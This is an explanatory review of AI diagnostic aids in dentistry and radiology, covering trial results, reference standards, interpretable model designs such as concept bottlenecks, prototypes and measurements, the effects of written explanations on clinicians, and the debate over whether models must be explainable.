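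Under this model, if dentists without AI lowered their cut-off until their specificity was also 85.4%, their sensitivity would be Φ(1.64 − 1.05), or about 72%, a few points below the 75.8% with AI. The calculation is rough, because it treats 23 dentists as one and real impressions may not follow such curves. Still, the trial's headline figures can't show how much the prompts helped dentists distinguish decay from sound enamel and how much the prompts just encouraged dentists to report more decay.

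Whether the extra reports do harm depends on the treatment. For an early enamel lesion, a dentist can recommend fluoride and better cleaning between the teeth, which does little harm if the tooth is sound. Drilling a sound tooth permanently removes healthy tissue. In 2021, Mertens and colleagues published a randomized trial of the program dentalXrai Pro for caries detection. Pul, Tichy and colleagues point out in *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* that dentists who used the program planned more invasive treatment. Trials of caries software therefore need to record which treatment dentists would choose for a lesion as well as whether they found it.

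### Marks for periapical lesions

Pul and colleagues tested the same program for a different task in a randomized trial published in 2025. Thirty dentists in Germany and Turkey looked for periapical radiolucencies on 50 panoramic radiographs. Each dentist read about half of the radiographs with the software, which colored suspected lesions orange, and the rest without it. The reference standard was a CBCT scan of each patient taken within seven days of the radiograph. The scans showed lesions on 106 of 1,251 teeth.

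The software hardly changed the dentists' overall sensitivity but more than halved their false positives, from 746 to 345 across all readings. The share of reported lesions that were real rose from 48.7% to 68.6%. The results differed with experience:

| Dentists | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | False positive rate without AI | False positive rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 46.0% | 45.8% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
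| Up to 10 years of experience (17) | 44.0% | 49.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 11 to 15 years (6) | 46.9% | 42.6% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| More than 15 years (7) | 50.8% | 41.4% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

The most experienced dentists had the highest sensitivity without the software and the lowest with it. Their drop was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 16.0 percentage points). The seven of them read roughly 370 diseased teeth in each condition, so they missed about 35 more with the software. The group is small, and Pul and colleagues caution that they sized the trial to measure the overall effect.

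About 5% of teeth have a periapical lesion in the population studies that Pul and colleagues cite. If dentists performed as they did overall in the trial, they would find 23 of the 50 diseased teeth among 1,000, with or without the software. They would wrongly report lesions in 41 healthy teeth without the software and in 19 with it.

The fall in false positives is surprising because the software had a specificity of 87% in an earlier evaluation on other images, well below the 95.7% that the dentists reached on their own in this trial. The dentists may have responded more to the absence of marks than to the marks, dropping a suspected lesion when the software showed nothing. This would remove many false positives and could also explain why the most experienced dentists lost correct findings. Pul and colleagues suggest other mechanisms, including that the software applies its thresholds more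 consistently than people do.

The trial shows what happened to the dentists' accuracy but not how often they caught the software's errors, because the published results don't separate the teeth on which the software was right from those on which it was wrong. The dentists could also switch between a standard and a high-sensitivity mode, so they didn't all see the same marks.

The software's effect on treatment was less certain than its effect on diagnosis. Dentists chose root canal treatment or another invasive option in 26.8% of cases with the software and 29.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the researchers, Falk Schwendicke, co-founded the company that makes the software, although the paper states that the work was independent of the company.

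In a crossover study of another program, Denti.AI, readers also looked for periapical lesions with and without the software's marks, this time on periapical radiographs. They performed better with the marks. Like the other trials, the study compared software with no software, so it can't show what an explanation would add.

AssistDent led dentists to report more caries, while dentalXrai Pro led them to report fewer periapical lesions. A practice can't assume that a product that reduces false alarms for one finding will also reduce them for another.

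### What counts as the right answer

Many accuracy figures in dental AI depend on people's readings of the same kind of image. Van Nistelrooij and colleagues pooled the opinions of at least four clinicians on each test radiograph and treated a combined score above 0.5 as disease. By this standard, their model detected caries more accurately than three dentists who hadn't taken part in the labelling.

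The comparison favors the model because the clinicians who supplied the test answers came from the same group of ten whose labels had trained it. They had also discussed practice images until they agreed. The model had learned this group's habits, while the three outside dentists had not. If the group tended to call faint shadows caries, the model would do the same and score well, and a dentist who disagreed would lose points even when the tooth was sound.

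Devlin and colleagues also relied on experts for their reference standard, so some of their false positives may be real lesions that the experts missed. If 25 of the 131 false positives with AI in the worked example were actually early decay, the share of reports of decay that were correct would rise from 37% to 49%. The true share could also be lower than 37% if the experts and the software both mistook the same harmless shadows for decay.

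CBCT is a stronger reference for periapical lesions because it shows the bone in three dimensions. Dentists find about 25% to 30% more of these lesions on CBCT than on flat radiographs, according to Pul and colleagues. Some of the lesions in their trial may not have been visible on the panoramic radiographs, which would help explain why sensitivity stayed below 50%. A mark or heatmap on the radiograph cannot make such a lesion visible to the dentist.

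But people still have to read the scans, and the two experts in the Munich trial agreed on 90.2% of their independent readings and settled the rest by discussion. The trial included only patients who had received a CBCT scan, who probably had more disease and more ambiguous findings than the average patient.

Burlea and colleagues took the periodontitis diagnoses from patient records, which included probing measurements and notes on bone loss for only some patients. The researchers couldn't go back to the original charts, so they can't say how many of the 22 false reports came from mistakes in the labels.

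In the infraocclusion study, two examiners set the reference by reading the panoramic radiographs. The diagnosis requires a tooth to sit about 1 mm or more below its neighbors, which a dentist can often see in the child's mouth. Examining the children would have given a reference that didn't depend on the radiographs.

### What a dentist can check at the chair

A dentist has an advantage over a radiologist reading a chest film, because the patient is usually in the room. Many findings therefore allow a direct check:

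| The software suggests | What the dentist can do | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Decay on a visible surface | Clean, dry and light the tooth, and feel gently for a break in the surface | How deep the decay goes |
| Decay between two teeth | Compare older bitewings, change the X-ray angle, or separate the teeth slightly for a few days | Whether an early lesion is present under an unbroken surface |
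| A periapical lesion | Test the tooth's response to cold and tapping, take a periapical radiograph, and consider CBCT | Whether a small dark area is active disease or healing bone |
| Bone loss from periodontitis | Measure the depth of the gum pockets with a probe | The exact shape of the bone defect |
| An infraoccluded primary molar | Compare its height with the neighboring teeth | Whether a borderline tooth will sink further |
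| A suspicious patch in a photograph of the mouth | Look at it, feel it and arrange a biopsy if needed | Little, if the biopsy includes the abnormal tissue |

A second X-ray angle is useful because a radiograph flattens the tooth. If two neighboring teeth overlap on a bitewing, their enamel can hide a lesion, and a beam from a slightly different direction may show the gap between them. A shadow created by the projection will often change shape or disappear, while a cavity should remain. For a periapical lesion, a second angle can also help separate the root tip from normal openings in the bone that lie in front of it.

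CBCT gives more information but exposes the patient to more radiation. In the Munich trial, the dose-area product, which combines the dose with the size of the exposed area, was about 13 times as high for the CBCT scan (1,179 mGy·cm²) as for the panoramic radiograph (91 mGy·cm²). Scanning every tooth that the software marks would be hard to justify, particularly if about half of the marks are false. A scan makes more sense when the result could change the treatment, for example when a dentist is considering a root canal on a tooth without symptoms.

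A second check helps most if it can fail only for different reasons than the first. In the worked example, the dentist using AI called 207 surfaces carious, and 76 of them were. If separating the teeth and looking directly confirmed 80% of the real lesions and wrongly confirmed 10% of the sound surfaces, the dentist would confirm 61 real lesions and 13 false ones. That would make 82% of the confirmed findings correct, up from 37% before the second check. A colleague who looks at the same bitewing may be about as accurate as direct inspection but add much less, because the same shadow may mislead both dentists.

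The check would also lead the dentist in this example to dismiss 15 real lesions. Follow-up can catch some of them if the decay is early. A later bitewing may show that a dark area has grown toward the pulp, the soft tissue inside the tooth. Van Nistelrooij and colleagues note that dentists recommend restorative treatment when this happens. A small change in exposure or angle can look like growth, so both need to match closely in the two radiographs. If the dark area hasn't changed, the dentist can avoid drilling but still doesn't know whether the first report was right, because an inactive lesion also stays the same size.

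Early enamel lesions between the teeth are the hardest case. There may be no cavity to feel, and the neighboring tooth hides the area from view. The most dependable reference is histology, in which a laboratory cuts the tooth into thin sections and examines them under a microscope, so it can only be used on extracted teeth.

When a dentist's reading of such a lesion differs from the software's, there may be no way to find out that day which is correct. The dentist can still choose a plan that is safe either way, such as fluoride, cleaning between the teeth and another bitewing after an interval suited to the patient's risk of decay.

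## Are models designed to give reasons easier to check?

When the software's answer about an early lesion differs from the dentist's, a heatmap can't reliably show what the software based its answer on. Some researchers therefore build models designed to base their answers on an intermediate result that a clinician can compare with the image, such as a radiographic finding, a similar earlier case or a length in millimeters. This only helps if the answer really depends on that result, and the model may still have reached the result for a bad reason.

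### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, called concepts, such as "enlarged heart" or "consolidation" on a chest radiograph. It then computes the diagnosis from those predictions, usually in a step small enough for a person to read.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used 40,083 radiographs and their reports to develop and test a model of this kind. A convolutional network estimates the probability of 11 concepts. A radiologist drew up a table of which concepts each of five diseases can produce, and the second stage may only use those links. It calculates how likely a concept is in a patient with a given set of diseases:

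P(concept present) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …

Each of the patient's diseases has its own η, the probability that the disease produces the concept. λ is the probability that the concept appears for some other reason.

Suppose that η is 0.67 for heart failure and an enlarged heart, and that λ is 0.1. An enlarged heart then appears in 1 − 0.9 × 0.33 = 70% of patients with heart failure and 10% of the others. If 20% of all patients have heart failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heart failure in a patient with an enlarged heart:

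(0.2 × 0.70) / (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.64

If the radiologist sees a heart of normal size on the film and corrects the concept, the probability falls to (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.08. The radiologist can judge whether the heart is enlarged and whether an enlarged heart suggests heart failure without knowing machine learning. But they can't check why the network classified the heart as enlarged, because that part is an ordinary convolutional network with unnamed weights.

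The model's average AUROC for the diagnoses was 0.797, compared with 0.683 for a network of the same type that predicted diagnoses directly from the image. So a readable second stage doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although 0.683 is low and the ordinary network may have been a weak baseline. The AUROC for the concepts ranged from 0.72 for consolidation to 0.91 for "unremarkable".

Rafferty and colleagues also let the second stage learn its own links, and it linked pneumothorax to "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46. Any radiologist would recognize this link as a mistake, which is an advantage over a list of 1,024 unlabeled weights.

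However, some of the concepts are hardly reasons. The table links pneumonia to "infection" and "pneumonitis", which are near-synonyms for it. The researchers also took both the concepts and the diagnoses from the text of the same reports, and counted an explanation as good if it named concepts from the report. They list evaluation by radiologists as a next step.

### Hidden information in the concept scores

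A concept's score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a network gives hazy films from one hospital an "opacity" score of 0.75 and those from another 0.95. A radiologist sees "opacity present" in both cases and agrees. But the second stage receives the exact score, so it can learn to identify the hospital and use that as a shortcut.

Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information about the diagnosis that the exact scores add to the yes/no concepts:

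leakage = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

H is the uncertainty about the diagnosis *y*, *c* is the yes/no concept, and *ĉ* is the exact score. If the two hospitals each supply half of the hazy films, and 20% of the first hospital's and 60% of the second's show pneumonia, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits without the exact score and 0.85 bits with it. The leakage is the difference, 0.12 bits, and none of it comes from the haze.

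*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) showed the effect on artificial data with concepts unrelated to the answer. A model that passed on exact scores still reached high accuracy. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should have.

The mammography results in Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, look like a clinical case of the same problem. They trained models to classify breast masses using concepts for shape, margin and breast density, but gave them concept labels for only 0% to 20% of the patients:

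| | AUROC for cancer | Average AUROC for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept model | 0.819 | 0.585 |
| Model that also used known links between concepts and cancer | 0.825 | 0.716 |

The standard model's concept predictions were not much better than chance, yet its diagnoses were almost as good as the second model's. The scores labeled "shape" and "margin" must have contained other useful information. However, Ma and Gilhuijs don't test for this leakage, and average performance can hide a few well-predicted concepts. A radiologist who read this model's concepts as its reasons would often have been misled.

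Accurate concepts don't rule out leakage either, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), which describes a test that a developer could run. The developer picks the concepts least related to the diagnosis and trains a simple classifier on them alone, once with their true values and once with the model's scores. If the model's scores predict the diagnosis better than the true values do, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

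Rounding the scores blocks the leakage in the hospital example, but it also discards real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.55 for a faint haze. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting a model to its concepts can make its answers much less accurate. This is a real trade-off when the list of concepts leaves out something important. But a model that gains accuracy through leakage uses information that the clinician can't see.

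### When a clinician corrects a concept

Unlike a heatmap, a concept model lets the radiologist correct the concepts it uses. If the software labels the margin of a breast mass as smooth but the radiologist sees spikes, they can change that label and get a new diagnosis score.

Ma and Gilhuijs simulated this by replacing every wrong concept with the right one. The AUROC rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. To get these gains, a user would have to know exactly which concepts were wrong. For lung nodules, the malignancy labels came from radiologists' ratings rather than biopsies. The concepts did too, so the corrected model was partly predicting one set of opinions from another, which makes the gain less impressive.

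A radiologist in practice will correct only the errors they notice, and this can make the answer worse. Suppose that a breast ultrasound model adds 2 to the class score for an irregular margin, adds 1.5 if the mass is taller than it is wide, and starts from −1. A cancer has an irregular margin and is wider than it is tall, but the model gets both concepts wrong:

| | Class score | Probability of cancer |
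|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Radiologist corrects only the orientation | −1 | 0.27 |
| Radiologist corrects both | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |

The two errors had partly canceled each other out, so correcting one lowered the probability for a patient who has cancer.

Developers can train models to reduce this harm, but Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Lower Harm Misleads* that a low harm figure is easy to misread. They measure how much a radiologist's corrections raise the model's error in some cases (harm) and lower it in others (gain). A model that ignored the corrections completely would have no harm, but also no gain. If a model has a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.20, corrections reduce its error by 0.15 on average. A model with a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.08 has less harm, but corrections reduce its error by only 0.06.

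Using three collections of breast ultrasound images, Lai and colleagues compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one, starting both from the same uncorrected predictions. Training for the worst correction reduced harm, but in all 21 comparisons it lost more benefit than the harm it prevented. A buyer told that corrections rarely do harm would therefore also need to know how often they help.

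### Prototypes and similar cases

A prototype model stores small patches from its training images and compares each new image with them. For every stored patch, the network finds the most similar place in the new image and gives the match a similarity *s*. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities:

*z* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *b*

Suppose a mammogram has a similarity of 3 to a stored cancer with a spiked margin, weighted 0.8, and a similarity of 1 to a stored cyst, weighted −0.5. If *b* is zero, the class score is (3 × 0.8) + (1 × −0.5) = 1.9. The radiologist can look at both stored patches, check whether a biopsy confirmed each diagnosis, and decide whether the new mass resembles the cancer.

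Clinicians can't see why the network rates two patches as similar. It compares lists of feature values, not pictures. Two patches can have nearly the same values because both show a spiked margin, but also because both images came from the same scanner or both patches include the edge of a muscle. A developer can investigate by changing one property at a time, such as the contrast or the margin, and recording how much the similarity drops.

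Other systems search an archive for similar images after the model has given its answer. These matches are post hoc explanations, and the answer may not depend on them. A single match can also be persuasive while proving little, because a large archive will contain a pneumonia that resembles almost any hazy lung. Showing the ten nearest cases would be more useful. If six had pneumonia and four had heart failure, for example, clinicians could also see that the diagnosis was uncertain.

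*RadPRISM* (2026) combines several of these ideas for radiology images. For each concept, it gives a label, an attention map and the best-matching snippet from an archive of reports. Readers rated the chest drain label correct in 81.6% and 91.5% of cases in two datasets of just under 100 cases each, and the map fully correct in 76.5% and 81.9%. These ratings measure plausibility, so they don't establish that the model relied on the area the map highlighted. Showing the "chest drain" label is still useful, because models are known to use drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax.

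Seeing a similar case doesn't reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice, as the experiment by Prinster's team showed.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The software usually needs a second network that can generate realistic radiographs. Starting from the patient's film *x*, it searches for a new image *x*′ that gets the desired class score *t* with as little change as possible:

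minimize (*z*(*x*′) − *t*)² + λ × distance(*x*, *x*′)

The number λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. The radiologist can switch between the two images to see the differences. Suppose the software flagged a pneumothorax in the original image, and the only change in the new one is that the lung reaches the chest wall. The flag then probably depended on the air around the lung.

The usual failure is that more than the disease changes. In the generator's training images, a pneumothorax often comes with a chest tube, so an image without the air may also lack the tube. These made-up scores show how a developer could separate the two:

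| Image | Class score for pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Original film | 1.8 |
| Air and tube both removed | −1.0 |
| Only the air removed | 1.5 |
| Only the tube removed | −0.7 |

The model relied mostly on the tube. A radiologist who saw only the first two images would notice that the air had disappeared, which they were looking for, and might not think about the tube.

A search that starts from the score may also find pixel changes that alter the score but are too faint for anyone to see. The generator is meant to prevent this by keeping the image realistic, but the differences then depend on the generator as well as the classifier. Edits that a person specifies in advance, like the marker swaps on COVID-19 films, avoid much of this problem, but a generated counterfactual might reveal a feature that nobody had thought to test.

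### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far change how the model works or produce new images. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to split the values inside an existing model into features that a person can name.

In the simplified two-unit caries network, a dark patch raised unit A by 2 and unit B by 1, and a filling edge raised A by 1 and B by 2. If both units read 3 for a new tooth, neither number means anything to a dentist, but (3, 3) is (2, 1) + (1, 2), so the tooth has one patch and one filling edge. The developer can then work out how much each adds to the class score.

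A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without knowing them in advance. It turns the list of unit values *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from them:

*f* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Vf* + *c*

Training minimizes |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in *f*). The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features.

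A clinician names a feature afterwards by looking at the images in which it is strongest, and might call it "edge of a filling". They can check whether the name fits, including in images where the feature is only moderately strong. The developer can then set the feature to zero and see how the caries score changes. This tests the feature's influence on the score, but not whether its name is accurate.

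The penalty can favor merging two features into one. If each direction has a length of 1, describing (3, 3) as a patch plus an edge takes a total strength of √5 + √5 = 4.47, while a single feature that points straight at (3, 3) takes only √18 = 4.24. So if decay and fillings often appear together in the images, the method may merge them, which would hide the shortcut in the situation where a developer most wants to find it. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and the part of *h* that it misses can still affect the model's answer.

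For now, this is a tool for developers with access to the model's internal values. A dentist using a commercial product can't run it. If the product showed a list of named features, the dentist would need to check it as carefully as a list of concepts.

### Measurements

A measurement pipeline is easier to check than any of these designs, because its last step is arithmetic on points that the clinician can see. Bone loss around a tooth is a good example. On a periapical radiograph, the model marks three points:

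- the enamel junction, where the enamel of the crown ends and the root begins
- the bone crest, the upper edge of the bone beside the tooth
- the root tip.

The software measures 4 mm from the enamel junction to the bone crest and 14 mm from the enamel junction to the root tip, so bone loss is 4/14, or 29% of the root length. Dentists commonly stage periodontitis partly by this percentage. A loss of 15% to 33% suggests stage II, and a greater loss suggests a severe stage.

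The dentist can see all three points on the radiograph. If the crest point is too high and they move it 1 mm toward the root tip, the result becomes 5/14, or 36%, and the tooth moves into the more severe group. If they instead move the root tip point so that the root is 15 mm long, the result is 27% and the tooth stays in the same group. A 1 mm error therefore matters more at the crest, so the dentist knows to check that point most carefully.

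Anyone with a ruler can recompute the percentage from the points, so no hidden information can affect it. A wrong scale doesn't change it either, because enlarging the picture by 10% turns 4/14 into 4.4/15.4, which is still 29%. But the reader also needs to see the formula. Healthy bone starts up to about 2 mm below the enamel junction, and a program that subtracts this distance from both lengths would report 2/12, or 17%, for the same points.

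The model still doesn't give a reason for putting a point where it did. It may have responded to the edge of the bone, or it may have learned that the crest is usually a certain distance below the crown. The second method would work on average patients but fail on those with unusual bone loss. But the dentist can see that a point is in the wrong place without knowing which method the model used.

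Dentists can check a point only if they can see the landmark. A crown can cover the enamel junction, the crest is often blurred, and bitewings usually don't include the root tip. In these cases, a dentist may accept the model's point because they have no better estimate, and the 29% then looks precise but is based on a guess. A tilted X-ray beam can also shift the bone relative to the tooth, so all three points can be correct on the image while the percentage is wrong for the patient.

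The 3D network that Burlea and colleagues trained produced only a blurred heatmap to support a diagnosis of periodontitis. A program that measured the bone at each tooth would have given the dentist numbers to compare with the scan and with probe measurements of the gum pocket.

Measurements work in radiology as well. Radiologists usually call a heart enlarged if the ratio of its width to the chest's is above 0.5, and a heart 15 cm wide in a chest 28 cm wide has a ratio of 0.54. But measurements work only for a narrow range of findings. No length or angle defines pneumonia, and an early enamel lesion has no sharp border to measure from.

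### Written explanations

Vision-language models take in an image and produce text, so they can give reasons in the form clinicians are used to. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested how such text affects the people who read it. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 films with advice that was right 70% of the time, 20 films for each type of explanation:

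| | No explanation | Heatmap | Text | Heatmap and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Seconds per film | 36.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 43.1 |

Participants liked the text best, but when the advice was wrong, it lowered their accuracy by 6.2 percentage points compared with heatmaps, and by 7.3 points compared with text and heatmaps together. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

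Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. The most dangerous combination was wrong advice with a largely correct explanation, such as an accurate description of a hazy area followed by the wrong cause. Participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with this kind of explanation than when it came with none.

Kayser and colleagues recommend combining text with heatmaps because the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation in cases where the advice was right and the explanation good, or the advice wrong and the explanation poor. Clinicians can't identify those cases in advance, because they would need to know whether the advice is right. The four conditions didn't differ significantly across all cases.

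A more recent paper, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), reports a better result for text explanations. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in different formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

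That figure combines the effect of the diagnosis with the effect of the explanation. Compared with a plain answer that had little or no explanation, the step-by-step format added 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). The ranges in this table depend on whether the explanation was correct:

| Format | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists followed right answers | Radiologists followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
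| Plain answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify GPT-4's errors, but the last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with step-by-step reasons as with a plain answer, so the reasons mainly led them to accept right answers more often.

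GPT-4 was also right on one more case in the step-by-step format. One case in 20 is worth up to 5 points, which could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the answers were correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect.

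The experiment is also weaker evidence about reading images than its setting suggests. In the published example, GPT-4's explanation repeats findings already given in the case description: a mass in the eye socket, tumors in the liver and diseased vertebrae. A radiologist could check most of that explanation against the description without looking at a scan.

### Errors in the written reasoning

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave models 50 difficult images with no case description. Radiologists named the right diagnosis in 83% of cases, trainees in 45% and GPT-5, the best of the five models, in 30%. The researchers then read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into types. These examples are all from GPT-5:

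- It missed a swelling at the lower end of a ureter and described cysts in kidneys that were normal, which led to a diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease.
- It correctly noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocation of the wrong joint.
- It listed signs of overinflated lungs on a chest film and then called the film normal.

A radiologist can catch the first error by looking at the kidneys. The third is visible in the text alone, because the conclusion contradicts the findings. Longer reasoning barely improved accuracy. At GPT-5's highest reasoning setting, accuracy rose from 25% to 26%, while the time per answer rose from 10 seconds to about 66.

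Accuracy has improved quickly since then. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's model reached 51% on the same 50 cases. A second version of the test has 200 cases and deducts points for confident mistakes. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The best models came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so the gap in points comes largely from wrong answers that the models gave with high confidence. The team has announced a new catalog of errors for this version, so it isn't yet clear how often the newer models still contradict their own findings.

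### Is the written reason the one the model used?

In the system that Kayser and colleagues built, the explanation can't have influenced the label, because the network computes the class scores first and a second part then generates an explanation for the label it is given. If the label is wrong, the text will usually support it anyway, which helps explain why the text misled people.

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the earlier ones, so reasons that come before the diagnosis can affect it. But in the example Spitzer and colleagues published, GPT-4 names the diagnosis in the first sentence and gives its "step-by-step" reasons afterwards. The researchers caution that explanations from language models can be unfaithful.

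Even when a model gives its reasons before its answer, they may leave out something that influenced the answer. A model could describe a hazy lung while a "PORTABLE" label on the film makes it more likely to answer pneumonia. The final answer also doesn't have to follow from the written findings, as GPT-5's normal report on overinflated lungs shows.

Developers can test this much as they test a heatmap. They can rerun the model with the haze removed from the film, then with the haze restored and the label removed. If the diagnosis changes only when the label is removed, and the text never mentions the label, the written reason misdescribes how the model reached its diagnosis. They need to repeat each run several times because these models can give different answers to the same image.

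A radiologist with one patient can't do any of this, but they can check each claim in the text, such as "cysts in both kidneys", against the image. If the claims are true, they still have to decide whether the findings support the diagnosis, as they would with a report from a colleague they have never met.

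## Must a model be explainable before clinicians use it?

Hospitals and dental practices already use software whose reasoning nobody can check. Some researchers accept this as long as it performs well in careful tests. Others think high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. Radiologists who use the software often want a heatmap. EU and US rules currently require neither interpretable models nor heatmaps.

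### Testing instead of explaining

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made an influential case against relying on explanations. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their case before replying to it. According to this summary, they argue that explanations can help people study how a model behaves over many cases, but can't help a clinician decide whether to trust it for a particular patient. Clinicians usually can't tell whether a particular explanation makes sense, so they rely on intuition. Ghassemi and her co-authors therefore want to base trust on thorough testing.

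In their reply, Cinà and colleagues concede most of this for images. They point out that a single pixel means nothing by itself. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the clinician doesn't know whether the model recognized the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. They think explanations work better for health records, where an input such as blood glucose has a clear meaning. Their defense of explanations for individual patients is therefore weakest for radiographs.

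A bad explanation can also be worse than none. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who say that explaining a black box after the fact produces "ersatz understanding," in which people wrongly believe they understand the model better.

Defenders of opaque models often compare them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. But plausible theories have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease more often than the control group.

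Doctors' own judgments are also partly opaque. A radiologist can say why a shadow looks like a nodule, but may have thought of the reason after making the judgment. A rule that favored readable models could harm patients if those models were less accurate. Suppose 100 people in a screening program have lung cancer. If an opaque model finds 85 of them and a readable one finds 80, with the same number of false alarms, the readable model misses five more cancers.

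How often radiologists reach the right answer with a model also depends on how many of its errors they catch. Suppose an opaque model is right in 90% of cases, and radiologists accept every right answer and correct 30% of the wrong ones. They reach the right answer in 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 93% of cases. With a readable model that is right in 87% of cases, they would need to correct 6 of the 13 errors in every 100 cases, or 46%, to do equally well. So a readable model could make up for being three percentage points less accurate, but only if it makes people much better at catching errors. Heatmaps haven't produced gains like this in reader experiments on radiographs. Explanations that give measurements or named findings might do better.

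Cinà and colleagues also dispute the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because operators need some knowledge of how the machines work to control the ways they can fail. They add that not knowing why a treatment works is a problem to solve, so it shouldn't set the standard for models.

Models also differ from drugs because their performance depends on the local machines, patients and threshold, whereas a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital. The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained on NIH films found almost none of the edema at Stanford. However, this is mainly a reason to repeat the tests at each hospital, and it doesn't show that an explanation would have helped.

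### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against both opaque models and post hoc explanations of them. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Since it doesn't, it must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that is correct 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the user can't tell which patients those are.

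This argument fits methods such as LIME, which approximate the original model with a simpler one. A Grad-CAM map makes no predictions of its own, so there is no rate at which its predictions agree with the network's. Rudin objects to heatmaps because they show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog. Maps for pneumonia and edema could look equally similar over the same hazy lung.

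Her main evidence that readable models can be accurate comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors. Three rules based on age, sex and previous offenses were about as accurate on data from a Florida county.

This result is hard to apply to radiographs. Age and previous offenses are already meaningful variables, but an imaging network has to learn useful features from the pixels. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks some forms of it need not reduce accuracy.

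Named inputs can make it possible to find and correct a dangerous pattern in a model. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

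Defenders of opaque models reply that the network's prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision without testing it for that use. They are right, but an ordinary test on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because the patients with asthma in those records also received intensive care. Anyone who read the weights could have noticed the danger, but an ordinary chest radiograph classifier has no weight labeled "asthma".

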